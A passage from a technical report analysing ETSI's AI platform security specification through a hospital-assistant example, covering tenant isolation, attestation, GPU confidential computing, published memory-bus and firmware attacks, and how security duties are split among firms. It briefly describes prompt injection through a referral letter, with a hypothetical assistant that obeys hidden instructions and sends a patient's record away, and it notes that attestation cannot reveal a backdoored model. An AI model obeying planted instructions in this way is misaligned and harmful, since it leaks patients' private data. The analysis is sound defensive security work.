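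Time-sharing is a weaker alternative, in which software switches between tenants on the same computing units. If the software fails to clear one tenant's data, the next tenant may be able to read it. Even if the data is cleared, delays can reveal that another tenant is active. ETSI recommends hardware isolation, which gives each tenant its own computing units and memory, over time-sharing. Since this is only a "should", a provider that relies on time-sharing can probably still claim to comply.

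No clause requires the provider to clear a partition's memory before giving it to the next tenant. The rule on exclusive use covers only memory that a tenant currently holds, though a buyer might assume it also requires clearing.

The layout of this clause could also cause confusion about which rules are binding. ETSI labels the rules on exclusive use and quotas "Example 1" and those on restricted access and network traffic "Example 2". Examples in a standard normally illustrate requirements without adding any. These rules use "shall", so ETSI almost certainly meant them to be binding, but an integrator would be wise to write them into its contract.

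ETSI also recommends separating prompts, data and reasoning to prevent injection attacks, in which a malicious user slips instructions to the model. Separation can keep one tenant's text away from another's. It is less likely to help against an instruction hidden in a referral letter, because the assistant has to give the same model both the letter and the doctor's question.

### What a tenant can rely on

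A cloud provider that meets every requirement but follows none of the recommendations gives the integrator a machine that checks its start-up software, confidential storage for its model, a share of the GPU that other tenants cannot use, and somewhere to send its logs. This is roughly guarantee G1 from the earlier two-layer example, that no tenant can read another tenant's memory.

The integrator's assumption A2 went further: nobody outside the assistant could read the memory, including the provider's administrators. ETSI requires the isolation service to give access only to "a restricted group of stakeholders, including administrators". This could mean that administrators belong to the group with access, or that the restriction applies to them too. Neither reading rules out access by administrators, so the integrator would have to ask for confidential computing explicitly.

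It would also lack evidence that the machine had started properly, because attestation is optional. The provider might hold the encryption keys, and data might pass unprotected between the processor and the GPU.

ETSI probably had practical reasons for leaving so much optional. Many accelerators already in use don't support hardware partitioning, and an edge server with a single tenant may not need it. A specification that required every protection would exclude a lot of equipment. But a claim of compliance alone doesn't show which optional protections are in place, so the integrator should ask the provider which recommendations it has followed.

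The interfaces are also advisory. In March 2026, two months before publication, ETSI changed "shall" to "should" in the annex that defines them, according to the specification's change history. Two platforms can therefore offer the same service through different calls, so an integrator that moved the assistant to another cloud might have to rewrite its security code.

### A baseline borrowed from household devices

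ETSI took part of the baseline for data centre platforms from EN 303 645, even though it wrote that security standard for household products that connect to the internet (the consumer Internet of Things).

One reason to use the consumer standard is that the rest of the specification has little on maintenance. In 2023 ETSI had a section on hardening that recommended fixing all known high-risk vulnerabilities, removing unnecessary software and separating the management network from the one that carries customers' data, but the 2026 specification has no such section. The consumer standard fills part of the gap with provisions on handling vulnerability reports, updating software and validating input. These are sensible minimums for any computer, and the specification goes beyond them in places. For example, it bans remote root access, while the corresponding provision for household devices is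 only a recommendation.

The consumer standard was a poor fit for other platform needs, because a household device doesn't usually run programs for rival companies and its owner doesn't need protection from a cloud provider's administrators. ETSI copied the consumer standard's checklist into an annex with little adaptation. By my count, 36 of the 78 provisions are mandatory, many of them only under certain conditions. Some of those conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device" and to consumers' consent. ETSI writes that the annex identifies provisions that cannot apply directly to platforms, but the checklist doesn't mark any as inapplicable.

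ETSI also contradicts itself about the checklist. An overview table lists the ban on universal default passwords as "n/a", but the annex makes it mandatory wherever users log in with passwords. If a supplier shipped every server with the same factory password, it could cite the table to defend this, and its customer could cite the annex to object. It is also unclear whether the checklist as a whole is binding. ETSI states that the consumer baseline applies and labels the annex normative, which means binding on anyone who claims to comply, but it lists the consumer standard among references that "are not required for conformance".

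Borrowing tested minimum requirements was reasonable, but ETSI should have rewritten them for servers. Until it does, the integrator's contract should state how quickly the provider must fix vulnerabilities.

### Detecting attacks without seeing inside the model

The inference-attack detection service detects attacks on a model in use. These include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model makes a mistake, and model stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries. ETSI recommends a "model-agnostic" service, meaning one that works without access to the model's internals.

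In the 2023 design, the application sends each query to a second model, a detector trained to recognise attacks, along with the user's identity and details such as the time and network address. The application can hold the query until the detector returns a result, which stops more attacks but delays every answer. It can instead send the query to both models at once, but then the main model may answer before the warning arrives. In both arrangements the application determines whether to block the query, so the integrator has to write the blocking logic.

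ETSI argued that a platform has to support many kinds of model and may not be responsible for looking inside them. This benefits the integrator, which doesn't have to show its fine-tuned weights to the cloud provider. The provider can also replace the detector when new attacks appear, without changing its customers' models. The approach seems well suited to detecting model stealing, since the evidence is largely in the pattern of queries.

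It is less convincing for adversarial examples. An alteration that fools one model may not affect another, and a detector that receives only the input cannot tell whether the main model is behaving abnormally. It could miss attacks designed for that model and raise alarms about harmless inputs. The detector is also a model, so attackers can look for inputs that fool both. ETSI seems to recognise the value of more specific monitoring, because elsewhere the specification recommends anomaly detection "tailored to model activities".

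The detector also creates a privacy problem. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it must read the queries, which in the hospital's case contain patient records. ETSI doesn't require the detector to run inside the same protected environment as the assistant. If it runs elsewhere, the integrator would be giving the provider data that the integrator had paid to keep private. The integrator could reasonably use the platform's detector against model stealing, but it should do its own testing of the assistant against adversarial inputs.

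### The 2023 report and China's standards

ETSI's 2023 report described five of the seven services. The specification added the other two, protection in processing and the model bill of materials. Designers still need the report for its detailed procedures for encryption, accelerator isolation, log protection and several other mechanisms. The report's scope excludes the physical destruction of a platform and its complete takeover through physical means or social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

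China has a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45958-2025, "Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform" (title as translated in SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions*). It was issued on 1 August 2025, with effect from 1 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *China*). Chinese officials published a draft for comment in May 2023, three months after ETSI's report. A law firm's summary of the draft, Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), mentions security modules and service interfaces for platform users, which are also central to ETSI's framework.

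The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) covers accelerators in a separate document, the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), which took effect on 28 May 2026. It is an association standard, not a national one, and companies including Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

CSAC gives a test and an expected result for every clause, though the tests for recommendations are optional for manufacturers. Testers take at least 100,000 measurements to check whether a chip leaks its keys through power use or electromagnetic signals. They make at least 10,000 attempts to bypass secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage, frequency or temperature. They test a TEE by trying to read its memory from the operating system, from the virtualisation software and with physical probes. ETSI's specification has no comparable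 tests, so two assessors could disagree about whether an environment is "secure".

CSAC is also stricter about known flaws. A chip's firmware must not contain any high-risk vulnerability that a recognised database published more than six months earlier. On other points, CSAC requires less than ETSI. It only recommends secure boot, and no clause covers dividing a chip between tenants. A platform designer therefore still has to check whether a chip that meets every Chinese requirement can support the secure boot and tenant isolation that ETSI requires.

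## How a platform proves what it is running

The integrator in the hospital example cannot enter the cloud provider's data centre to check what its rented machine is running. It can ask for signed evidence, called attestation, but ETSI makes this optional, so the integrator has to require it in the contract.

### Measured boot

Attestation begins with a root of trust, a hardware component that other checks start from and that everyone has to trust unchecked. In many servers this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds a unique key from its manufacturer. When such a server starts, built-in firmware measures the early programs as they load, and the measuring can continue up to the operating system (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). A measurement is a hash of a program's code, so it changes if anyone alters the code.

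Unlike secure boot, measured boot doesn't stop an altered program from running, but it keeps a record that somebody elsewhere can check. The TPM keeps this record in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end.

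A toy version shows why the rule works. Let H multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the firmware, operating system and assistant have the measurements 12, 45 and 30. The register goes to 12, then to 29 (7 × 12 + 45 = 129), then to 33 (7 × 29 + 30 = 233). If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement becomes 46, the register ends at 40. If the programs are unaltered but the first two start in the opposite order, it ends at 19.

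Once the altered operating system is running, it could submit a false measurement of the assistant. In the toy version, it could submit 23 instead of 30, and the register would end at 33, the same value as for an unaltered system. A real hash function prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result. The TPM signs the final value with an attestation key, and certificates link that key to the TPM's maker or, in some clouds, to the provider.

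Confidential virtual machines use the same idea. They run inside a TEE, and the processor encrypts their memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. Intel's version, TDX, measures the virtual machine once when it is created and has four more registers to record what loads afterwards. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, measures only the launch, according to Rezabek and colleagues. So on AMD, the integrator needs another way to cover software that loads later.

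### Releasing the key to the hospital's model

The integrator wants to run its fine-tuned weights on the rented machine without giving the provider's administrators a readable copy. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own. The key server then works like this:

1. The integrator builds the assistant's software and calculates the measurements that a correct machine should produce. These are the reference values.
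2. The rented machine creates a confidential virtual machine and measures the software as it loads.
3. The key server sends a random number. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks for a report containing the random number and a hash of the public key. A TDX report has a 64-byte field for data of this kind.
4. The processor's attestation system signs the report.
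5. The key server checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the firmware is recent enough. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights inside its protected memory. If anything differs, the server sends nothing, and the provider is left with a file it cannot read.

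The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key should stop an attacker from showing the server one machine's report and collecting the key on another. The integrator must also update the reference values after every operating system patch, because each patch changes the measurements. If the integrator forgets, the key server will reject the integrator's own machine and the doctors won't be able to use the assistant.

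### What a match leaves open

A match is good evidence of which code started and on what kind of chip, but it doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. If an attacker exploits a vulnerability in the approved operating system a week after start-up, the start-up measurements will still match.

A match also does not show that the model behaves well. The integrator can add a hash of the weights file to the measurements, but the hash does not reveal whether the model has a hidden backdoor. An assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter and sends the patient's record away would pass attestation both before and after doing so. A developer's signature is better evidence of where the model came from.

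The measurements can also miss the tables that a host gives each virtual machine to describe its hardware. These tables can contain code. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites work by Takekoshi and colleagues showing that a malicious host can use them to inject code into the virtual machine's kernel, because attestation of the initial boot excludes them. The integrator should therefore ask what the measurements cover as well as whether they match.

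*PAL*M* (2026) tries to extend attestation to properties of large generative models. It assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described, and it does not cover attackers who tap the memory bus or swap the GPU.

### Joining the CPU's protection to the GPU's

Most of a large model's computation runs on the GPU, so protecting only the main processor (the CPU) is not enough. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company publishes only a high-level description of how this works, and much of the software is closed source. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out many of the details by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the hardware, and by reading patents.

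The GPU cannot provide this protection by itself and has to work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's driver, running inside that virtual machine, establishes a shared secret with the GPU, and both derive their encryption keys from it. A verifier in the same virtual machine then fetches the GPU's certificates and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It also requests the GPU's signed report and compares the 64 measurement records in it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, the user can start using the GPU.

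From then on, data passes between the two chips through a staging area that the provider's software can access. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it in protected memory.

| Evidence | Key that signs it | Who stands behind the key |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX report | An attestation key that a second key, tied to the processor, certifies | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP report | A key derived from the chip's secret and its firmware version | AMD |
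| GPU report | A key derived from the GPU's secret and its firmware measurements | NVIDIA |
| GPU reference values | NVIDIA's publishing key | NVIDIA |

*C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, combines the GPU's and CPU's evidence in one report. A checking service verifies both, but the CPU is the "trust anchor".

The hospital no longer has to rely on the provider's administrators to keep out of the assistant's memory. It still relies on Intel or AMD for the processor, on NVIDIA for the GPU and its reference values, and on the integrator for the assistant's code. It also relies on the provider to keep the machine running, since neither the CPU's protection nor the GPU's covers availability. Somebody also has to prevent physical tampering with the server's hardware.

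The protection has some gaps even when it works as intended. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host's side and found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero once confidential mode was on, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what those fields are for. The host could also see, and partly alter, information about the commands passing between the CPU and the GPU, although the commands themselves were encrypted. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

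Slower performance is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput. Standard software lost 30–40%, though better configuration would remove most of that loss, and training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing firm, and they measured the slowdown without testing whether the protection is secure.

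### Who relies on it

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100s in production, and that no cloud offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. AI companies have since built services on the technology. *TDXRay*, which describes an attack on Intel's TDX, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the vendors that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference. One example is Private Processing, Meta's system for WhatsApp. The six vendors do not necessarily all use Intel's version or protect every query this way.

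### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three exploit a trade-off in how server chips encrypt memory. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes with a stronger scheme. Its server chips use a simpler scheme to protect as much as a terabyte, and the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory bus can therefore recognise repeats, and the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current.

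| Attack | Memory type | Technology attacked | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A signing key, and forged reports that passed Intel's check |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |

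SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel still uses SGX programs to sign TDX reports.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, and KU Leuven named data-centre maintenance staff as one group who could carry out the attack. WireTap extracted a key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the move to DDR5 made TEE.fail more serious because the newest confidential virtual machines run on servers with that memory.

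*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack carried out with second-hand equipment. The Intel machines the team attacked had every update and Intel's best trust status, so a careful verifier would have had no reason to reject them. With a stolen key, the team could use any computer to sign a report containing whatever measurements it chose.

An attacker therefore doesn't need to enter the provider's data centre or touch the server that holds the hospital's data. He could buy a genuine Intel server, extract its key at home and forge a report that matches the integrator's reference values. If he could also divert the key server's connection to his own computer, the key server would send him the key to the weights.

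The GPU check failed in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from one computer as if it came from another. They then ran two applications, one a front end for a language model, without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

The attack did not require forging NVIDIA's signature, because the report was true. A genuine GPU somewhere was in confidential mode with approved firmware. But the report could not establish that this GPU was attached to the machine presenting the report. A verifier learns that from the confidential virtual machine, which sets up the link to the GPU and collects its report. Once an attacker can fake the virtual machine's evidence, a real GPU report proves very little. In assume-guarantee terms, NVIDIA's guarantee depended on a false assumption about Intel's product.

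The newer Blackwell GPUs still depend on a CPU TEE for memory isolation and code verification, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that face attacks by states.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented the next interposer attack in September 2026. It uses a cheap board that drops some writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor carries on with old data. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which somebody might have noticed, but this board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attack affects confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD, and on Intel's TDX an attacker can also use it to forge attestation reports.

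### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not regard the 2025 attacks as breaches of their promises. Intel (2025) responded to the first two by saying that it had stated the limits of this encryption in 2021 and would not register a vulnerability. Intel's announcement on the third, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel offers an integrity mode on its newer server chips that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

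The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". I think the vendors describe accurately what their documents promise, but Schneier is right about why people buy the product. A customer who pays for confidential computing usually wants to exclude the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machine. How much this matters depends on where the machine is.

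In a well-guarded cloud, the vendors' position is fairly reasonable. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider is unlikely to get an interposer into such a building, but a technician might, and KU Leuven warned that the attack can leave no trace. The employee argues that installing one would involve so many people that somebody would talk. In this setting, confidential computing means that only the few people who can open the hospital's server could read a patient's record, rather than everyone with administrator access. That is worth paying for, but it does not satisfy assumption A2, that nobody outside the assistant can read its memory.

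A colocation site, where several firms keep their own servers in a building that another company runs, is harder to judge. Guards control the front door, but staff and contractors from many firms have legitimate reasons to be inside. A locked cage and cameras would help. If the integrator owns the server, the hospital may also want proof that the integrator cannot read the records. Attestation alone cannot prove this, because the integrator can open its own machine at any time.

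The exclusion is least acceptable for an edge device. When the integrator puts a copy of the assistant on a server in the hospital's basement, it is mainly worried that someone on site will copy the weights, and the vendors exclude that attacker. A contractor with a key to the basement could have a whole weekend alone with the server. The patients' records are less of a concern because the hospital already holds them. The integrator should assume that a determined person could copy any model it installs there, and should keep its most valuable weights somewhere else.

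### Attacks that need no access to the building

Several attacks in 2026 needed only control of the host's software. Vendors cannot call these out of scope as physical attacks, and confidential computing is meant to resist a malicious host.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that misdirects memory traffic inside AMD processors while the machine starts. It gives the host full access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and can forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that followed in September. It interferes with the same internal connections, so that AMD's security processor treats memory protections as set up when they are not in place.

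Vendors usually fix flaws in a processor's firmware by releasing an update with a higher version number. Verifiers can then reject machines that report an older version. AMD designed its signing keys to support this. Each chip repeatedly hashes a secret seed to produce the key for a given firmware version, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Old firmware cannot reverse the hash, so it cannot obtain a newer version's key.

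Shen and Qin broke this scheme on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to support SEV-SNP. They extracted the seed using only software, and anyone who has the seed can calculate the key for every version. A Milan machine with vulnerable firmware can then produce a valid report that its firmware is up to date. AMD replied in April that an internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack starts from a flaw the company had already disclosed. That answer is weak because a verifier relies on the version number to tell whether a machine has fixed a disclosed flaw, and an attacker can now forge that number on Milan. An integrator could reasonably refuse to release keys to Milan processors.

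In the TDXRay attack, a malicious host infers sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by watching shared resources such as the processor's caches, without extracting the processor's keys. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this if it follows Intel's guidance on side channels. Intel's guarantee therefore depends on how the integrator writes that software, and an integrator that has never read the guidance would not know that it had to follow it.

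The connection to the TEE is another weak point. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

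### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation report shows what a machine is running but not where it is. If the integrator knew that a report came from a processor in a guarded building, a key stolen from an unguarded processor elsewhere would be much less useful to an attacker. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking the processor's location, or accepting reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places.

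The large cloud providers differ in what they can prove. According to the Ritual post, Azure's evidence includes a certificate chain confirming that the virtual machine runs in Azure. However, the processor's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's, and customers cannot confirm that the running version matches the published source code. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but its standard attestation has no Google signature confirming where the machine runs, so someone could run the same firmware outside Google's cloud and get a report that looked identical. Google was reportedly working on a fix, and its managed container service does issue signed tokens. Amazon's Nitro attestation has a single signature from Amazon and is easy to check, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so the customer has to trust Amazon anyway.

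Intel has published a standard method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so old endorsements become useless to someone holding a stolen key. The tools had not shipped when the Ritual employee wrote, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a stronger link. Their design combines the confidential virtual machine's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and checks that the two sets of measurements agree. An attacker would then have to defeat both the chip maker's root of trust and the provider's. The team built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, but it would not yet work on AMD, whose reports lack measurements of what loads after launch. A separate alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to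 confirm which provider controls a machine. This is slow because they have to check each processor individually.

All of these proposals bring the cloud provider back into the trusted computing base, but in a smaller role. The hospital no longer has to trust every administrator, but it does have to trust the provider to guard its servers and to sign only for machines it controls. A signature doesn't show whether a technician has opened a server, so the integrator's contract should specify who may do so and require the provider to report each time it happens.

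## How duties are divided between developers, operators and platforms

The firms behind the hospital's assistant have to divide many duties among themselves, including deciding who may open a server. ETSI's standard for models and systems assigns most of these duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, and contains little about the cloud provider. Other organisations have published their own divisions of the work, which often assign the same task to a different firm.

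### Doing a task, answering for it and paying for it

A contract should distinguish between three meanings of "responsible". A firm can carry out a task, be accountable for it, or be liable if it goes wrong. Only one party is accountable for a task, and it must answer for the task even if others carry it out. A liable party must pay compensation or a penalty under a law or contract.

Suppose the hospital pays the integrator to manage staff accounts, and an engineer forgets to close the account of a doctor who has left. The integrator failed to carry out the task, but the hospital may still be accountable, because it decides who may see its records and should have checked the integrator's work. If the former doctor then reads a patient's record, a court or regulator will decide whether the hospital, the integrator or both are liable.

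Published schemes use "responsible" in different senses. ETSI lists the roles "primarily responsible" for implementing each principle, mostly meaning those that do the work. In Microsoft's model, whoever performs a task is generally also accountable for its security. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, separates doing the work from being accountable for it and leaves liability to laws and contracts. It cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy.

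### What ETSI requires of each role

| Role | In the hospital example | Main required duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's publisher and the integrator | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts; separate development from live use; record where public training data came from; test before release; supply security updates where possible |
| System operator | The integrator and probably the hospital | Apply controls to the risks it finds; plan for recovery from attacks on AI; test before deployment; log system and user actions; tell end-users how the system uses their data |
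| Data custodian | The hospital and the sources of the original training data | Check that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data; keep an inventory; protect sensitive data |
| End-user | Doctors and clerks | Protect sensitive data |
| Affected entity | Patients, on a generous reading | None |

Developers and system operators share many duties. Both must analyse threats, limit what the system may do on other systems, prepare for incidents and publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Eleven of the 13 principles list both roles as primarily responsible. The principle on supply chains also lists data custodians, but none of its provisions assigns them a duty.

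This overlap causes trouble when two firms hold the same role. The integrator and the hospital are both system operators, and every operator must log system and user actions. The integrator can log what the assistant did, while the hospital's record system can log who opened which record. ETSI doesn't divide a duty between two operators, so their contract has to specify who keeps which logs. Otherwise, each might assume that the other keeps the logs an investigator would need.

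ETSI notes that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models. The publisher of the open-weight model may therefore consider itself excused from some duties, such as providing training records that an integrator needs.

### Four handovers

Some of the standard's most useful provisions cover the points where one firm hands its work over to another. A companion guide from ETSI (2025), written for the previous version of the standard, illustrates them with four invented cases, including a chatbot and a fraud-detection system.

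Provision 5.1.3-2 requires that system operators be told about threats a developer cannot resolve, so that they can include them in their own threat models. Operators must then tell end-users. In the guide's example, an application that summarises documents may obey instructions hidden in them, and an operator that knows this can check incoming PDFs. In the hospital case, the integrator would warn the hospital about referral letters, and the hospital would warn its doctors.

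These warnings pass only down the supply chain. No provision requires the hospital to tell the integrator about a weakness it discovers, or the integrator to tell the model's publisher, although both suppliers must publish a way to report one. A warning also doesn't always help the person at the end of the chain, because a doctor who knows that letters can contain hidden instructions still can't see those instructions.

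Under provision 5.2.3-2, a system operator may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it can justify the choice in writing. It must also assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with end-users. ETSI accepts commercial reasons. In the guide, a fraud-detection vendor finds a model on a public hub that produces fewer false positives than any alternative, but the model has no documentation and its developer cannot supply any. The vendor records how the model compared with the alternatives, scans the model file for hidden attacks, tries the model on low-risk cases and hires former members of the development team to help with testing. An integrator could justify an undocumented medical model in the same way, and the doctors would receive the explanation but have no say in the choice.

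Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so they cannot rely on the publisher's results alone. The integrator has another reason to test, because its fine-tuning changes the model. But in the chatbot example, ETSI lets the firm consult external evaluations instead of running its own, which is much less than the provision requires. Read literally, the provision also applies to the hospital, which could hardly run such tests without the integrator's help.

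Provision 5.4.1-1 requires developers to supply security updates "where possible" and notify system operators, who must deliver them to end-users. A developer that cannot supply an update needs a contingency plan. Passing on updates is routine for ordinary software but harder for open weights. The publisher may not know who downloaded them, and the integrator, having fine-tuned the old version, has to fine-tune the corrected one and test the result before the hospital gets the fix.

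ETSI sets no deadline for any of these steps. The guide's examples include fixing critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours and giving users at least a month's notice of a model update. If a critical fix arrives as a new version of the model, the integrator cannot follow both examples. Its contract with the hospital should therefore allow urgent fixes without the usual notice.

At several handovers, ETSI requires a firm to do the work but only recommends passing on the result:

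| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Telling operators, who tell end-users | Describing the likely impact and what to do about it |
| System design | Keeping an audit trail | Giving the documentation to operators and data custodians |
| Security testing | Testing before release and again before deployment | Sharing the developer's findings with operators |
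| Updates | Supplying patches where possible | Letting operators try changes before release |
| Outside providers | Assessing them before working with them | Making sure that they follow the standard |

The integrator could therefore comply without giving the hospital the documents and test results the hospital needs for its own duties. An external developer must give operators "all necessary information" for their guidance to end-users, which might help the hospital. But that provision is about guidance on using the system, so the integrator could argue that it doesn't cover security test results.

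### A standard with no platform provider

ETSI's model and system standard covers cloud providers only as suppliers to developers and system operators. Even its "Secure the infrastructure" principle applies to developers and system operators. Under provision 5.2.2-6, if they use cloud services, their contracts "should" support compliance. ETSI also recommends that operators obtain assurance from outside parties that have responsibility for AI security risks. The only firm requirement for dealing with a cloud provider is to assess it first.

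A good contract can make up for much of this. In the guide's chatbot example, a firm leaves a model provider that refuses to put certain protections in its contract. The firm moves to a provider whose terms cover encryption, data isolation and retention, limits on logging, and a ban on retraining with customer data. This works for a customer that can switch providers, but a small integrator renting scarce GPUs may have to accept the provider's standard terms.

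ETSI also suggests asking the cloud provider for evidence that it complies with the standard. A provider that only rents out machines would struggle to provide this evidence, because many of the duties concern models it did not choose.

ETSI tries to connect the two standards in Annex F of the platform specification. It writes there that the platform's role "can be mapped as system operators", and lists 19 provisions of the model and system standard beside that role. For most of them, it identifies a platform function that would help. For example, log protection supports the audit trail, and training recovery supports disaster planning. But the model and system standard assigns two of the 19 provisions, on audit trails and on separate development environments, to developers alone.

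The annex is normative, but its entries state only that the platform "should comply" with the relevant functions. The specification only recommends monitoring for intruders, so both the function and compliance with it are recommendations. The annex omits all four handover provisions but includes five on informing and supporting end-users. ETSI matches those five only to a general note that the platform helps provide assurance that the system works as designed.

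### Can a landlord be a system operator?

A cloud provider that rents out GPUs looks after the infrastructure, while the customer decides what runs on it. ETSI defines system operators as organisations responsible for deploying a model and system "within their infrastructure", or for maintaining it. In the hospital's case, the cloud provider fits this definition only in part, because it owns the infrastructure but the integrator deploys the assistant.

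The cloud provider can carry out only some of the duties. It can log who used its machines and restore a failed server, but it can't re-run evaluations on a model it can't read or justify the integrator's choice of model. It also can't tell the doctors how the assistant uses their data, since it doesn't know who they are or what the assistant does.

Better security makes the mismatch worse, because the confidential computing design in ETSI's platform specification locks out the platform's own administrators. A provider that adopts it is less able to do an operator's work than one that leaves tenants' memory readable. The provider could regain that ability by inspecting its tenants' models, but the integrator pays for confidential computing to prevent such inspection.

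On a more sympathetic reading, the cloud provider supplies the tools and the integrator keeps the duties. ETSI claims only that "some of the items" can be mapped, and the list is a useful guide to what an operator can ask a platform for. The label also suits a cloud firm that hosts models for its customers, because such a firm does deploy them.

"System operator" is the wrong name for a cloud provider that only supplies infrastructure. An integrator might take the name literally and believe that the provider had taken over the assistant's logging or recovery. A separate role for infrastructure providers would avoid this confusion, and two of the other published schemes have one.

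### Three other ways to divide the work

Microsoft divides an AI service into platform, application and usage layers. The customer's share of the duties depends on whether it buys a finished application (software as a service, or SaaS), builds on a managed platform (PaaS) or rents infrastructure (IaaS). The platform layer covers the infrastructure, the training data and the model's weights. In the hospital's case, the model's publisher, the integrator that fine-tunes it and the cloud provider would all work in that layer, so the scheme does little to divide duties between them. It suits a customer that gets its model and infrastructure from the same company.

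Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished applications because these need the least expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep knowledge of data science and AI security. This is sound advice for a hospital without an AI team, though it also steers customers towards Microsoft's own Copilot products.

CoSAI's framework, approved on 26 May 2026, extends three-layer models like Microsoft's to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The added layers cover industry regulation, data owners and the model's supply chain. CoSAI also defines eight kinds of party, including a platform provider. Its main principle is "exactly one accountable party per activity". Elsewhere, the framework applies this rule to each component, although one component can involve several activities. For example, the part of the assistant that fetches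 documents is one component, but different parties could be accountable for choosing the documents, checking permissions and screening the text.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) takes the form of a long spreadsheet of control objectives, which are statements of what security measures should achieve. It has five roles:

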